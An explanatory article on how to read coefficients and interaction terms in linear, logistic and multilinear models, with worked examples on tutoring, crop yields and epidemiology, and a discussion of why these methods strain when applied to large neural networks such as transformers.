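# Interpreting linear and multilinear models, and whether the methods extend to large neural networks

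## What is a multilinear model, and what does it mean to interpret one?

A linear model predicts a quantity by multiplying each of several inputs by a fixed number and adding up the results. A multilinear model does this too, but also multiplies inputs by one another before adding. Both have a reputation for being understandable, because anyone can print out the numbers and look at them one at a time. The credit-scoring company FICO gave interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression, a linear model that uses a curve to convert its total into a probability. Lipton (2016) cites FICO's choice while questioning that reputation in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*.

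Large neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots, also consist mostly of weights, additions and multiplications. But they have billions of weights, and printing them out doesn't explain how the networks work. Whether the methods for interpreting a small model also work on a large one depends on what makes the small one interpretable.

### Linear and multilinear models

With two inputs, x₁ and x₂, a linear model has the form

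y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

where y is the prediction, b₀ is a constant, and b₁ and b₂ are the coefficients, or weights. Suppose y is the yield of a field, x₁ the water it gets and x₂ the fertiliser. Under this model an extra unit of water adds b₁ to the yield however much fertiliser the field has had. If water does more good on a fertilised field, the model needs a product term:

y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₁₂x₁x₂

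The new term represents an interaction, the part of a prediction that depends on two or more inputs jointly and is not the sum of their separate contributions. The coefficients on single variables, b₁ and b₂, are the main effects.

The model y = 1 + 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 4x₁x₂ is linear in each variable separately, but not in both together. With x₂ held at 0, it is the straight line 1 + 2x₁, and with x₂ held at 1, it is the straight line 4 + 6x₁. The same happens if x₁ is fixed and x₂ varies. If both variables change together, so that x₁ = x₂ = t, the prediction is 1 + 5t + 4t², which is a curve. (Strictly, the model is "affine" in each variable, since the lines need not pass through the origin, but "linear" is the usual word.) Statisticians can still fit such a model by ordinary linear regression, because the prediction is linear in the coefficients and x₁x₂ can be treated as one more column of data.

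The general form has one coefficient for every subset of the variables. For three variables that means eight:

y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + b₁₂x₁x₂ + b₁₃x₁x₃ + b₂₃x₂x₃ + b₁₂₃x₁x₂x₃

A multilinear model of n variables has 2ⁿ coefficients, and no variable appears squared. If every variable can only be 0 or 1, leaving out the squares loses nothing, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. Any rule that assigns a number to each combination of inputs then matches exactly one multilinear formula, but that formula has as many coefficients as there are combinations.

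The neural-network literature uses "multilinear" slightly more broadly. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) put a 1 in front of the list of inputs, take n copies of the longer list, form every product that uses one entry from each copy, and take a weighted sum of the products. With two inputs and two copies, the list (1, x₁, x₂) gives nine products, of which six are different: 1, x₁, x₂, x₁x₂, x₁² and x₂². Squares appear because both copies contain the same inputs. The name comes from the fact that the result would be linear in each copy if the copies could vary separately. Since the copies are always identical, the result is an ordinary polynomial of degree n in the inputs.

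The product x₁x₂ appears twice among the nine products, once in each order, and only the sum of its two weights affects the output. Weights of 3 and 1 therefore give the same function as weights of 2 and 2. Researchers split the total evenly, which makes the table of weights symmetric. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues rely on a theorem that each polynomial has exactly one symmetric table.

Researchers use "multilinear" in the narrower, statistical sense, which excludes squared terms, for regression and for the interaction models they fit to a network's behaviour by switching parts of its input on and off. They use the wider sense for networks built out of multiplications.

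### Vectors, matrices, tensors and eigenvectors

A vector is a list of numbers, such as one patient's measurements. It also has a direction. For example, (1, 1) points along the diagonal between two axes. The dot product measures how well two vectors match. It is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, and it is zero when the vectors are at right angles. A linear model is the dot product of the inputs with a vector of coefficients, plus a constant.

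A matrix is a table of numbers. Multiplying a vector by a matrix means taking the vector's dot product with each row, so each row can act as a separate linear model of the same inputs. A matrix can also hold a weight for every pair of inputs. The entry in row i and column j weights the product xᵢxⱼ, and the diagonal entries weight the squares. A tensor is an array with any number of indices, so vectors (one index) and matrices (two) are both tensors. A tensor with three indices can hold a separate table of pair weights for each of several outputs. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) describes a whole neural-network layer in this way.

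Eigenvectors make a table of pair weights easier to take in. For any symmetric matrix there is a set of directions v₁, v₂ and so on, all at right angles to one another, and a number λ for each, such that the weighted sum of all the pair products equals

λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

The directions are the eigenvectors and the numbers are the eigenvalues. Each term squares the dot product of the input and one eigenvector, then multiplies the result by the corresponding eigenvalue. The simplest example is the product x₁x₂, which equals ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². One direction is the sum of the inputs, with a positive weight, and the other is their difference, with a negative weight. (Scaled to length one, the directions have eigenvalues of ½ and −½.) There are no cross terms between directions, so each term can be studied separately, but each direction now mixes several inputs. Squaring also discards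 the sign, so an input and its negative give the same output. When a few eigenvalues are large and the rest are close to zero, a few terms approximate the function well, and researchers say that the matrix has low rank.

### The parts of a neural network

A neural network is a chain of layers. A basic layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector, and applies a nonlinear function to each entry. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. One linear map followed by another is still a linear map, so without the nonlinear function a network of a hundred layers could do no more than a network of one. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its activations, which change with the input while the weights stay the same. A single entry in the layer's output is called a neuron.

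Most current language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) both survey their parts. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and starts with a vector for each one. Every layer then computes two updates, one from attention and one from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and adds them to the vector. The running total, called the residual stream, is the starting vector plus all the updates so far, so researchers can split a prediction into contributions from separate parts. These contributions are not independent, because each part computes its update from the total so far.

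Attention moves information between tokens. For a pair of positions, it multiplies each entry of one position's vector by each entry of the other's, weights the products, and sums them into a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive proportions that sum to one. Each position's update is a sum of linearly transformed vectors from the positions it can attend to, weighted by these proportions. A transformer has many of these attention heads in parallel. Every transformer therefore already multiplies activations together, although softmax makes the full attention computation more than a polynomial.

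The MLP works on each position separately. In its classic form it computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the vector from the residual stream, W₁ maps it to a much longer vector, σ is a nonlinearity, and W₂ maps the result back to the original length. Many newer models instead use a gated unit, which multiplies the same input by two matrices to get two long vectors, applies a nonlinearity to one of them, and then multiplies the two entry by entry. Meta's Llama 3 uses a version called SwiGLU. Removing the nonlinearity from a gated unit gives a bilinear layer, which Pearce and colleagues study.

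Both surveys omit layer normalisation from their formulas. This step is another nonlinearity, because it rescales each vector by an amount that depends on the vector itself. Barez and colleagues justify the omission by noting that the step acts much like a linear map for any fixed input.

### What a reader may want from an interpretation

People who ask for an interpretation of a model may want to know what it computes, why it gave a particular prediction, or what they can learn from it about the world. A good answer to one of these questions may not answer the others well.

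*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) reserves "interpretability" for what a model computes, which depends on its structure, and uses "explainability" for the link between a model and existing scientific knowledge. A model can be interpretable without being explainable. For example, astrophysicists describe the density of dark-matter halos with simple formulas and know how each parameter shapes the curve, but they cannot explain why the curve has that form.

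Even in a linear model, explaining a single prediction is different from listing the coefficients. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives the contribution of input i as bᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where bᵢ is the coefficient, xᵢ is the person's value for that input, and μᵢ is the average value. An input with a large coefficient therefore contributes nothing for someone whose value is exactly average.

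That formula gives credit only to inputs that the model uses. Chen and colleagues compared it with a scheme that also spreads credit over correlated inputs, and found that the better choice depends on the question. They first trained a logistic regression to predict default from a lending website's records. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs under each scheme and reset them to the average one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster under the scheme that credits only the inputs the model uses. Then they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of the genes plus noise, and fitted a linear model that keeps few nonzero coefficients. Here, spreading the credit recovered more of the 40 genes, because such a model tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. The second experiment shows that a faithful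 account of a model can omit genes a biologist would want to find. It doesn't show how well either scheme finds real causes, because the response was artificial and purely additive.

*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction with a model that predicts strokes from age, profession, exercise and body mass index. Even if the model's estimate of a patient's risk, 15%, is exactly right, the weight on exercise does not measure the effect of more exercise, because changing one habit may change the other inputs too. In another example, a bank tells a rejected applicant that they would have got the loan with two pets and a salary £5,000 higher. This may be true of the bank's model, but buying the pets would not make the applicant more likely to repay.

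In *Position*, Karimi (2026) similarly sorts questions into those about data, models and decisions, and argues that a complete answer to any of them requires the true causal model of the relevant system. This requirement is easier to meet for questions about a model's own workings, because the relevant system is the model itself, and anyone who has the weights has all of it. Answering questions about the world requires causal knowledge that the weights alone do not supply.

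### How a model outgrows the simple reading

Small models are readable for several reasons at once, and each kind of growth removes a different one.

A model with more variables is harder to grasp as a whole. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can hold all of it in mind and work through the calculation in a reasonable time. A linear model with thousands of inputs fails this test and may be less transparent than a compact neural network, even though its formula has the same form as that of a linear model with few inputs.

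Higher-order products add many coefficients to interpret. A model with 1,000 variables has 1,000 main effects, 499,500 possible pair coefficients and more than 166 million possible triple coefficients. With these products in the model, a main effect also can't be interpreted alone. In the example above, the slope for x₁ was 2 or 6, depending on x₂.

When a model has several layers, its weights no longer show the coefficients of the whole function. If each layer computes a polynomial of degree two, the degree doubles with every layer, and ten layers give a polynomial of degree 1,024. Attention raises the degree faster. The version without softmax that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues describe has degree five in a single layer. The number of stored weights grows only in proportion to depth, but each layer's weights describe only that layer. A single tensor containing the coefficients of the whole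 function soon becomes too large to write out as layers are added.

Networks with other nonlinearities may have no such tensor. ReLU, softmax and the Swish function in SwiGLU are not polynomials, so no finite table of coefficients reproduces them exactly. A ReLU network follows a linear formula as long as the same neurons stay active, but the formula changes when the input changes enough to switch a neuron on or off. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues concede that their method, which only works on networks built entirely from polynomials, excludes most leading architectures.

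Finally, the inputs may have no plain meaning. We can interpret a coefficient on age because we know what age is. Inside a network, the inputs to a layer are activations, and many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using directions that are nearly at right angles. A feature here is a direction in the activations that researchers take to stand for something. To find features, they often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Barez and colleagues warn that many features found this way may be illusory or have no causal effect on what the model does.

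## What does a coefficient in a linear model say?

A coefficient is easy to misread, even when every input has a plain meaning, as age does. It is usually read as the change in the prediction per unit of its variable, with the other variables held fixed. This is exactly true of the formula in a model without product terms, but it can mislead when people apply it to the patients, pupils or pollution being modeled.

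Suppose a school records weekly tutoring hours, an earlier mark and a final mark for each of six pupils. The numbers are invented and contain no noise, so the calculations give whole numbers.

| Pupil | Tutoring (hours) | Earlier mark | Final mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 1 | 80 | 85 |
| C | 2 | 80 | 90 |
| D | 2 | 50 | 60 |
| E | 3 | 50 | 65 |
| F | 4 | 50 | 70 |

Least squares, the usual fitting method, picks the coefficients that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. Here it finds a perfect fit:

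final mark = earlier mark + 5 × tutoring

### The standard reading, phrase by phrase

"The change in the prediction" is a change in the model's output. The 5 comes from comparing different pupils, such as A and B, not from observing a change in any one pupil. We could also use it to work out how taking up tutoring would affect a pupil, but only if pupils with the same earlier mark and different amounts of tutoring were otherwise alike.

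Holding the other variables fixed may be impossible in practice, even though it is easy in a formula. If savings are income minus spending, no household can raise its income while keeping both spending and savings the same. Varaksin and Panov (2020), in *Linear Regression Models in Epidemiology*, object to the standard reading for this reason. In their example, a researcher regresses the rate of illness on the concentrations of several pollutants and takes each coefficient as the extra illness caused by one more unit of that pollutant. This assumes that the pollutants can vary independently, but if they are correlated, a rise in one usually comes with changes in the others.

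"The others" also covers only the variables in the model. The regression above holds nothing fixed about the pupils' sleep or their teachers.

### Units and standardisation

The size of a coefficient depends on the unit in which its variable is measured. If the school records tutoring in minutes instead of hours, the coefficient drops from 5 to about 0.083 and every prediction stays the same. Ranking the variables by their raw coefficients therefore puts tutoring above the earlier mark (5 against 1) when it is recorded in hours, but below it when it is recorded in minutes. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, recommend units that represent meaningful differences, such as decades of age and packs of cigarettes a day. With years and single cigarettes, the coefficient for a substantial effect can look negligible.

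The common remedy is to standardise the variables by measuring each in standard deviations. In this class, one standard deviation of tutoring is 1.29 hours, which adds about 6.5 marks to the predicted final mark. One standard deviation of the earlier mark is 15 marks, which adds 15. Dividing by the standard deviation of the final mark, 10.8, gives standardised coefficients of 0.60 for tutoring and 1.39 for the earlier mark, so the earlier mark now has the larger coefficient. Ding (2024) shows in *Linear Model and Extensions* that the standardised coefficient equals the correlation when there is only one input. With several correlated inputs it is not a correlation and can exceed one, as the 1.39 does here.

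Standardised coefficients share the same units, but they depend on who is in the sample. If tutoring hours varied twice as much at another school, the standardised coefficient for tutoring would double from 6.5 to 13 marks, although the coefficient per hour would still be 5. For yes-or-no variables, the standard deviation depends on how common the condition is. It is 0.5 for a disease that affects half the sample and about 0.1 for one that affects 1%, so a rare and devastating disease can rank below a common and mild one. Such a ranking shows which variables account for the differences among the people sampled, but it's a poor guide to which variable would have the most effect if someone changed it.

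### The part of a variable that the others do not predict

Least squares never holds anything fixed. What it does instead is described by the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem, which takes its name from papers of 1933 and 1963. To get the coefficient on x₁:

1. Regress x₁ on the other inputs, and keep the leftover r, the part of x₁ that they do not predict.
2. Regress y on r. The slope is the coefficient that x₁ has in the full model.

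The proof for two inputs takes a few lines. Write the fitted model as y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + e, where e is the error, and take the covariance of both sides with r:

Cov(y, r) = b₁Cov(x₁, r) + b₂Cov(x₂, r) + Cov(e, r)

The leftover r is uncorrelated with x₂, because step 1 removed everything that a straight line in x₂ could predict. The error e is uncorrelated with both inputs, and therefore with r, which is a combination of them. The last two terms are therefore zero. And since x₁ is a linear function of x₂ plus r, its covariance with r is simply the variance of r. This leaves

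b₁ = Cov(y, r) / Var(r)

In the class, pupils with an earlier mark of 80 average one hour of tutoring, and those with 50 average three. Subtracting the matching average from each pupil's hours gives leftovers of −1, 0, 1, −1, 0 and 1 for A to F. The products of the leftovers and the final marks add up to −80 + 90 − 60 + 70 = 20, and the squared leftovers add up to 4. Dividing 20 by 4 gives 5, the coefficient from the full model.

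So the 5 compares pupils who had more tutoring than their earlier mark would predict with pupils who had less. Ding warns against reading more into it. The theorem is pure algebra and applies wherever the data came from, but actually holding a variable constant requires an experiment or assumptions about how the data arose.

### How an added variable can flip a sign

If the school had never recorded the earlier mark, we would have to regress the final mark on tutoring alone. The slope would be −4, so each extra hour of tutoring would go with a final mark four points lower. With the earlier mark included, the coefficient on tutoring is +5. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

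A rule known as Cochran's formula accounts for the difference exactly. The slope in the short regression equals the slope in the long one, plus the coefficient on the omitted variable times the slope of the omitted variable on the included one. Pupils with one more hour of tutoring had earlier marks 9 points lower on average, so

−4 = 5 + 1 × (−9)

The tutored pupils did worse because they had started further behind.

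If the school wants to know what an hour of tutoring adds among pupils who start at the same level, the −9 is omitted-variable bias. This bias arises only if the omitted variable has a nonzero coefficient in the long regression and is correlated with the included variable. An analyst who cannot measure the omitted variable can still use the formula to work out how strong both relationships would have to be to overturn a result.

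The −4 is still the right number for someone who knows only how much tutoring each pupil had and wants to predict the final marks. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) recommends treating the slopes of one variable in two different regressions as different quantities, and labelling each with the set of variables in its model. Varaksin and Panov examine a proposal to correct the held-fixed reading by adding up all the changes that usually accompany a change in x₁, and show that the total is always the slope from the one-variable regression. They count this as a failure of the proposal, but it is better seen as confirmation that letting the other variables change as they usually do, and comparing people for whom those variables are equal, are separate questions with separate answers.

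### Collinearity

If the other inputs predict a variable almost perfectly, little is left over from which to estimate its slope. This is collinearity. Ding gives the variance of a coefficient as

Var(bⱼ) = σ² / Σ(xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ)² × 1 / (1 − Rⱼ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the outcome, the sum measures how spread out xⱼ is, and Rⱼ² is the share of the variance of xⱼ that the other inputs predict. The last factor is the variance inflation factor. In the class, Rⱼ² for tutoring is 0.6 and the factor is 2.5. At 0.99 it would be 100, which makes the standard error ten times as large.

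When two inputs are perfectly correlated, the data don't determine their separate coefficients at all. If a model contains a person's height in both centimetres and inches, then 2 × centimetres and 1 × centimetres + 2.54 × inches give identical predictions, as do infinitely many other pairs of weights. When the correlation is imperfect, the errors in the two coefficients still tend to offset each other. If the inputs are positively correlated, an overestimate of one coefficient tends to come with an underestimate of the other. Their combined contribution can therefore be well estimated even when the split between them is close to arbitrary. For the same reason, collinearity does little harm to predictions as long as new cases show the same correlation.

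Dropping one of the correlated variables makes the table tidier, but the remaining coefficient is then that of the shorter regression, with its omitted-variable bias. Ridge regression, which penalises large squared coefficients, always produces a single answer, but if two inputs are identical, it splits the weight evenly between them because of the penalty, not the data. Adding a correlated variable doesn't always reduce precision. If the variable also explains much of the outcome, it reduces the noise, and the standard errors of the other coefficients may shrink.

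### When the true relation is not a straight line

Least squares fits a straight line to any data. Ding fits one to an outcome equal to x² plus noise. If x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the slope is 0. If it is spread between 0 and 1, the slope is 1, and between −1 and 0 it is −1. The slope changes with the range of x, even though the relation between x and the outcome stays the same. Brannath and Scharpenberg (2014), in *Interpretation of Linear Regression Coefficients Under Mean Model Miss-Specifications*, find the same effect with the curve 1 + x + x². For a symmetric distribution of x, the slope is 1 plus twice the average of x, so it is 1 in a population centred on 0 and −1 in one centred on −1.

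The held-fixed reading therefore depends on the linear equation being correct, an assumption that usually goes unstated, as *Models as Approximations I* (2014) points out. If the equation is wrong, there is no single change per unit for the coefficient to measure. Several statisticians have looked for an interpretation of the coefficient that doesn't require the equation to be correct.

With one input, the slope is a weighted average over pairs of people. Each pair contributes its difference in the outcome divided by its difference in x, with weight proportional to the squared difference in x. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) uses this fact to reword the meaning of a coefficient as the average ratio of differences in the outcome to differences in the variable, after linear adjustment for the other inputs. For the curve x², the ratio for any pair is the sum of the two x values. Between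 −1 and 1 the positive and negative sums cancel, so the slope is zero.

In a second interpretation, the coefficient on a continuous variable is a weighted average of the true curve's slopes at different points. *Semiparametrically efficient estimation of the average linear regression function* (2018) recounts this result by the economists Angrist and Krueger. The result holds if the model has a separate constant for every combination of the control variables' values.

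Most regressions include their controls only as linear terms, which may bias the average. *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World* (2025) splits the covariance in the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell formula into two parts. One reflects how the outcome changes with the variable. The other appears whenever the variable's average is a nonlinear function of the controls, because linear terms then don't remove everything the controls could predict. Suppose an outcome depends only on the square of age, and income also follows the square of age, plus noise. A regression on age and income, with no squared term, gives income a positive coefficient even though income has no effect, because income stands in for the missing squared term.

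Brannath and Scharpenberg interpret the slope in terms of populations. They ask how far the average outcome could move if the population were reweighted to change the mix of x values by a standard amount. If the reweighting must be a linear function of x, the answer is the absolute slope times the standard deviation of x. If any reweighting is allowed, the answer is at least as large. When the outcome is x² and x ranges from −1 to 1, the linear answer is 0 and the unrestricted one is about 0.30, so the slope can be zero even when the relation is strong.

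These readings give a coefficient a definite meaning without assuming that the true relationship is linear. But the averages they use depend on the distribution of x in the sample, so, as Ding notes, a slope from one setting may not hold in another. Plotting the errors against each input is an easy way to check whether this problem is serious.

### Prediction, causation and the Table 2 fallacy

A coefficient can be useful for prediction even when it is worthless as a guide to action, like the one on pets in the bank's loan model. Using it for prediction only requires that the pattern continue in new cases, but interpreting it causally also requires knowing which variables affect which.

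Researchers can choose their variables carefully for one causal question and still make the mistake of reading every coefficient in the table causally. Westreich and Greenland called this the Table 2 fallacy, because medical papers usually describe the subjects in Table 1 and list the adjusted estimates in Table 2. One study they criticise examined whether violence at work leads people to take psychotropic drugs. It listed the estimate for violence alongside those for gender, age, cohabitation, education and income, without indicating that these estimates might mean different things.

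Suppose the school gives more tutoring to those of the six pupils with lower earlier marks, and nothing else affects both tutoring and the final mark. Then the coefficient of 5 on tutoring is the total effect of an hour of tutoring, but the coefficient of 1 on the earlier mark is only the direct effect of a better earlier mark. It leaves out the effect of getting less tutoring. A pupil who starts 30 marks ahead gets two hours less tutoring, which lowers the final mark by 10, so the pupil finishes 20 marks ahead. Each extra mark at the start therefore raises the final mark by two thirds of a mark in total.

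Westreich and Greenland use the example of a study of whether HIV infection raises the ten-year risk of stroke. They assume that age affects smoking, HIV infection and stroke, and that smoking affects HIV infection and stroke. A model with all three variables then gives the total effect of HIV. It gives only the part of smoking's effect that does not pass through HIV, and only the part of age's effect that passes through neither smoking nor HIV.

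They then add an unmeasured factor that affects both smoking and stroke. The coefficient on HIV remains valid, because the factor is connected to HIV only through smoking, which the model includes. The coefficient on smoking is now biased, since it includes some of the factor's effect on stroke. The coefficient on age is also biased, because the model adjusts for smoking, as it must to estimate the effect of HIV. Age and the unmeasured factor both influence smoking, so among people who smoke equally the two become correlated, even if they were unrelated in the population. For example, if smoking is more common among the old, a young heavy smoker is more likely than an old one to have the other factor. Epidemiologists call a variable with two such causes a collider.

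One solution is to fit a separate model for each question. In the version without the unmeasured factor, estimating the total effect of smoking requires a model without HIV, and estimating the total effect of age requires a model with age alone. *Reflection on modern methods* likewise advises that generalised linear models (the family that includes linear and logistic regression) should generally be different for different exposures.

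Opinions differ on whether to report the coefficients of control variables. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, considers them not worth reporting in a study of one exposure. Westreich and Greenland would allow them if the text labels them as direct effects and the model includes whatever confounds them. They note that a researcher who has no data on smoking may need its direct effect to judge how much omitting it matters. Their rule seems right for a reader who wants to understand the fitted model, because its predictions also depend on the control coefficients.

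### Odds ratios

The stroke model is a logistic regression. If p is the probability of the outcome, the sum of weighted inputs gives the logarithm of the odds:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Raising x₁ by one unit adds b₁ to the log odds, which multiplies the odds by e^b₁, the odds ratio. An odds ratio of 2 raises a probability of 10% to about 18% and a probability of 50% to about 67%, so it does not double the probability.

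Many analysts therefore convert the coefficients into average marginal effects, which are average changes in probability. Ding does this for a study of an email encouragement and flu-related hospital admissions. The estimated average effect was a drop of 1.5 percentage points in the probability of admission, but it was not statistically significant.

In a linear model, adding a variable that is uncorrelated with the others leaves their coefficients unchanged. Odds ratios lack this property. Suppose half of a population carries a gene, and a treatment is equally common among carriers and non-carriers. The treatment raises the probability of recovery from 10% to 50% in non-carriers and from 50% to 90% in carriers. The odds rise from 1/9 to 1 in non-carriers and from 1 to 9 in carriers, so the odds ratio is 9 in both groups. Overall, recovery rises from 30% to 70%, and the odds ratio is (7/3)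 / (3/7), or about 5.4. A model without the gene therefore gives 5.4 and a model with it gives 9, even though the gene is not a confounder. The difference in probability is 40 percentage points in each group and overall.

Statisticians call this noncollapsibility. One explanation is that each person has a hidden score, equal to the weighted inputs plus noise, and recovers when the score is above zero. Nobody observes the score, so its units are arbitrary, and logistic regression sets them by giving the noise a fixed variance of π²/3. Adding the gene explains some of what had counted as noise, and rescaling the smaller remaining noise to the fixed variance enlarges the other coefficients. The effect is slight when the outcome is rare in every group, which is why Westreich and Greenland assume a rare outcome in their example. With common outcomes, a logistic coefficient may grow when the analyst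 adds a variable, or differ between two datasets, even if the input's effect on the probability is the same.

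## How is an interaction between two variables read?

A product term makes the slope of one input depend on the value of another, as in the first section's example, where the slope of x₁ was 2 or 6. In the general two-variable model

y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₁₂x₁x₂

the terms that contain x₁ add up to (b₁ + b₁₂x₂)x₁, so its slope is b₁ + b₁₂x₂. The interaction coefficient b₁₂ is therefore the change in the slope of x₁ when x₂ rises by one unit. By symmetry, it is also the change in the slope of x₂ when x₁ rises by one unit. The main effect b₁ is the slope of x₁ only where x₂ is zero. If x₂ is an adult's weight in kilograms, b₁ describes people who weigh nothing.

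### Moving the zero point

Ding shows how confusing this can be by regressing pupils' reading scores on their maths and social studies scores. He fits the regression without the product of the maths and social studies scores, with the product, and with the product after centring, which means subtracting the average from each score.

| Coefficient | No product | Product | Product, centred scores |
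|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.504 | −0.111 | 0.481 |
| Social studies | 0.354 | −0.220 | 0.374 |
| Maths × social studies | – | 0.0113 | 0.0113 |

Without the product term, both main effects are highly significant. When the product is added, it is significant (p = 0.03), but both main effects become negative and are no longer significant (p = 0.71 and 0.42). With centred scores, both main effects are positive and significant again.

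Maths still matters, because −0.111 is its slope only for a pupil who scored zero in social studies, and the average score was 52.4. At the average, the slope is −0.111 + 0.0113 × 52.4, or 0.48, which is the coefficient in the last column. The slope is 0.34 for a pupil with 40 in social studies and 0.62 for one with 65. The two models with a product make the same prediction for every pupil.

Centring also cuts the standard error of the maths coefficient from 0.29 to 0.06, because a slope in the middle of the data can be estimated more precisely than one far outside it. Centring doesn't change the coefficient or standard error of the product, although some analysts hope it will sharpen that estimate too, since an uncentred product tends to be highly correlated with its two factors.

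The algebra is short. Measure x₁ from c₁ and x₂ from c₂, so that x₁ = u₁ + c₁ and x₂ = u₂ + c₂. Substituting and multiplying out gives

y = (b₀ + b₁c₁ + b₂c₂ + b₁₂c₁c₂) + (b₁ + b₁₂c₂)u₁ + (b₂ + b₁₂c₁)u₂ + b₁₂u₁u₂

Every coefficient except the highest-order one depends on the choice of zero for each variable. In a model with three variables and all their products, only the triple coefficient b₁₂₃ stays the same when the zeros move. For example, moving the zero of x₃ by c₃ changes the coefficient on x₁x₂ from b₁₂ to b₁₂ + b₁₂₃c₃. A change of units alters the size of the highest-order coefficient but not its sign.

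Hao and Zhang (2015), in *A Note on High Dimensional Linear Regression with Interactions*, give an extreme case, using a function that Turlach proposed in 2004:

y = (x₁ − 0.5)² + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + noise

The function's first term multiplies out to x₁² − x₁ + ¼, so x₁ has a coefficient of −1. Measuring x₁ from 0.5 makes the coefficient 0, and measuring it from 1 makes it +1. A researcher could thus report a negative effect, no effect or a positive effect without changing the function's predictions. The same problem applies to interactions between two variables, because a square acts like an interaction of a variable with itself.

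Hao and Zhang suggest counting a variable as important if any term that contains it, alone or in a product, has a nonzero coefficient. This definition gives the same answer wherever each variable's zero point is set. They define the sign of a main effect only for variables centred at their means.

Another option is to report the average marginal effect, which here is the average slope over the people in the sample. For x₁ it is b₁ plus b₁₂ times the mean of x₂, the same number that centring produces. Kümpel and Hoffmann (2022), in *A Formal Framework for Generalized Reporting Methods in Parametric Settings*, favour averaged slopes because, they argue, coefficients on products of continuous variables are not easy to interpret even in linear regression. However, an average can hide large differences between people, since a slope of +1 for half the population and −1 for the other half averages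 to zero.

### One table, two sets of coefficients

When both variables are switches, the whole model fits in a table of four numbers. Suppose a farmer waters some fields (x₁) and fertilises some (x₂), and gets these yields:

| | Not fertilised | Fertilised |
|---|---|---|
| Not watered | 10 | 13 |
| Watered | 12 | 20 |

If 0 stands for "no" and 1 for "yes", the model that reproduces the table is

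y = 10 + 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 5x₁x₂

Watering adds 2 to an unfertilised field and 7 to a fertilised one, and the interaction is the difference, 5. Fertilising adds 3 to a dry field and 8 to a watered one, and the difference is again 5.

Many researchers code "no" as −1 and "yes" as +1 instead. With z₁ and z₂ for the recoded switches, the same table gives

y = 13.75 + 2.25z₁ + 2.75z₂ + 1.25z₁z₂

Zero now lies halfway between "no" and "yes", so each main effect is an average over both settings of the other switch. Watering adds 2 or 7, depending on the other switch, which is 4.5 on average. Its coefficient is half of 4.5, because going from −1 to +1 is a step of two units. The product's coefficient is a quarter of 5, because both switches move in steps of two units.

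| Term | 0/1 coding | What it measures | −1/+1 coding | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10 | Yield with neither treatment | 13.75 | Average of the four yields |
| Watering | 2 | Gain from watering an unfertilised field | 2.25 | Half the average gain from watering |
| Fertilising | 3 | Gain from fertilising a dry field | 2.75 | Half the average gain from fertilising |
| Product | 5 | Extra gain from watering if the field is fertilised | 1.25 | A quarter of that extra gain |

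Mathematicians call the 0/1 coefficients the Möbius coefficients of the function and the −1/+1 coefficients its Fourier coefficients. For two switches, the Möbius coefficients given in *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) are the differences used above. For a larger set of switches, the coefficient combines the outputs for all its subsets, adding an output if the subset leaves out an even number of switches and subtracting it if the number is odd. *Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024) applies this to language models by treating each word as a switch that is off when the word is masked. According to *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026), every standard score for the interaction between two inputs to a machine-learning model is a weighted sum of Möbius coefficients.

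The signs of Fourier coefficients depend on a convention. *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria* (2016) uses parity functions, which equal +1 when an even number of the chosen switches are on and −1 when an odd number are. This convention codes "on" as −1, so the main effects in the table become −2.25 and −2.75, while the product's coefficient stays 1.25.

An advantage of Fourier coefficients is that, when all combinations are equally common, dropping one term and refitting doesn't change the others. Dropping the product from the −1/+1 model leaves the watering and fertilising coefficients at 2.25 and 2.75, whereas dropping it from the 0/1 model changes them from 2 and 3 to 4.5 and 5.5. The squares of the Fourier coefficients, excluding the constant, also add up to the variance of the four yields, 14.19. Watering accounts for 36% of this variance, fertilising for 53% and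 the interaction for 11%.

Geneticists, who call an interaction between mutations epistasis, use both sets of coefficients. Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan (2016), in *The Context-Dependence of Mutations*, show that rival definitions of epistasis differ mainly in which set they use. Biochemists usually start from the natural, or "wild-type", protein and measure what each mutation does to it, which gives Möbius coefficients. Others average a mutation's effect over all the genetic backgrounds in which it could occur, which gives Fourier coefficients apart from scaling.

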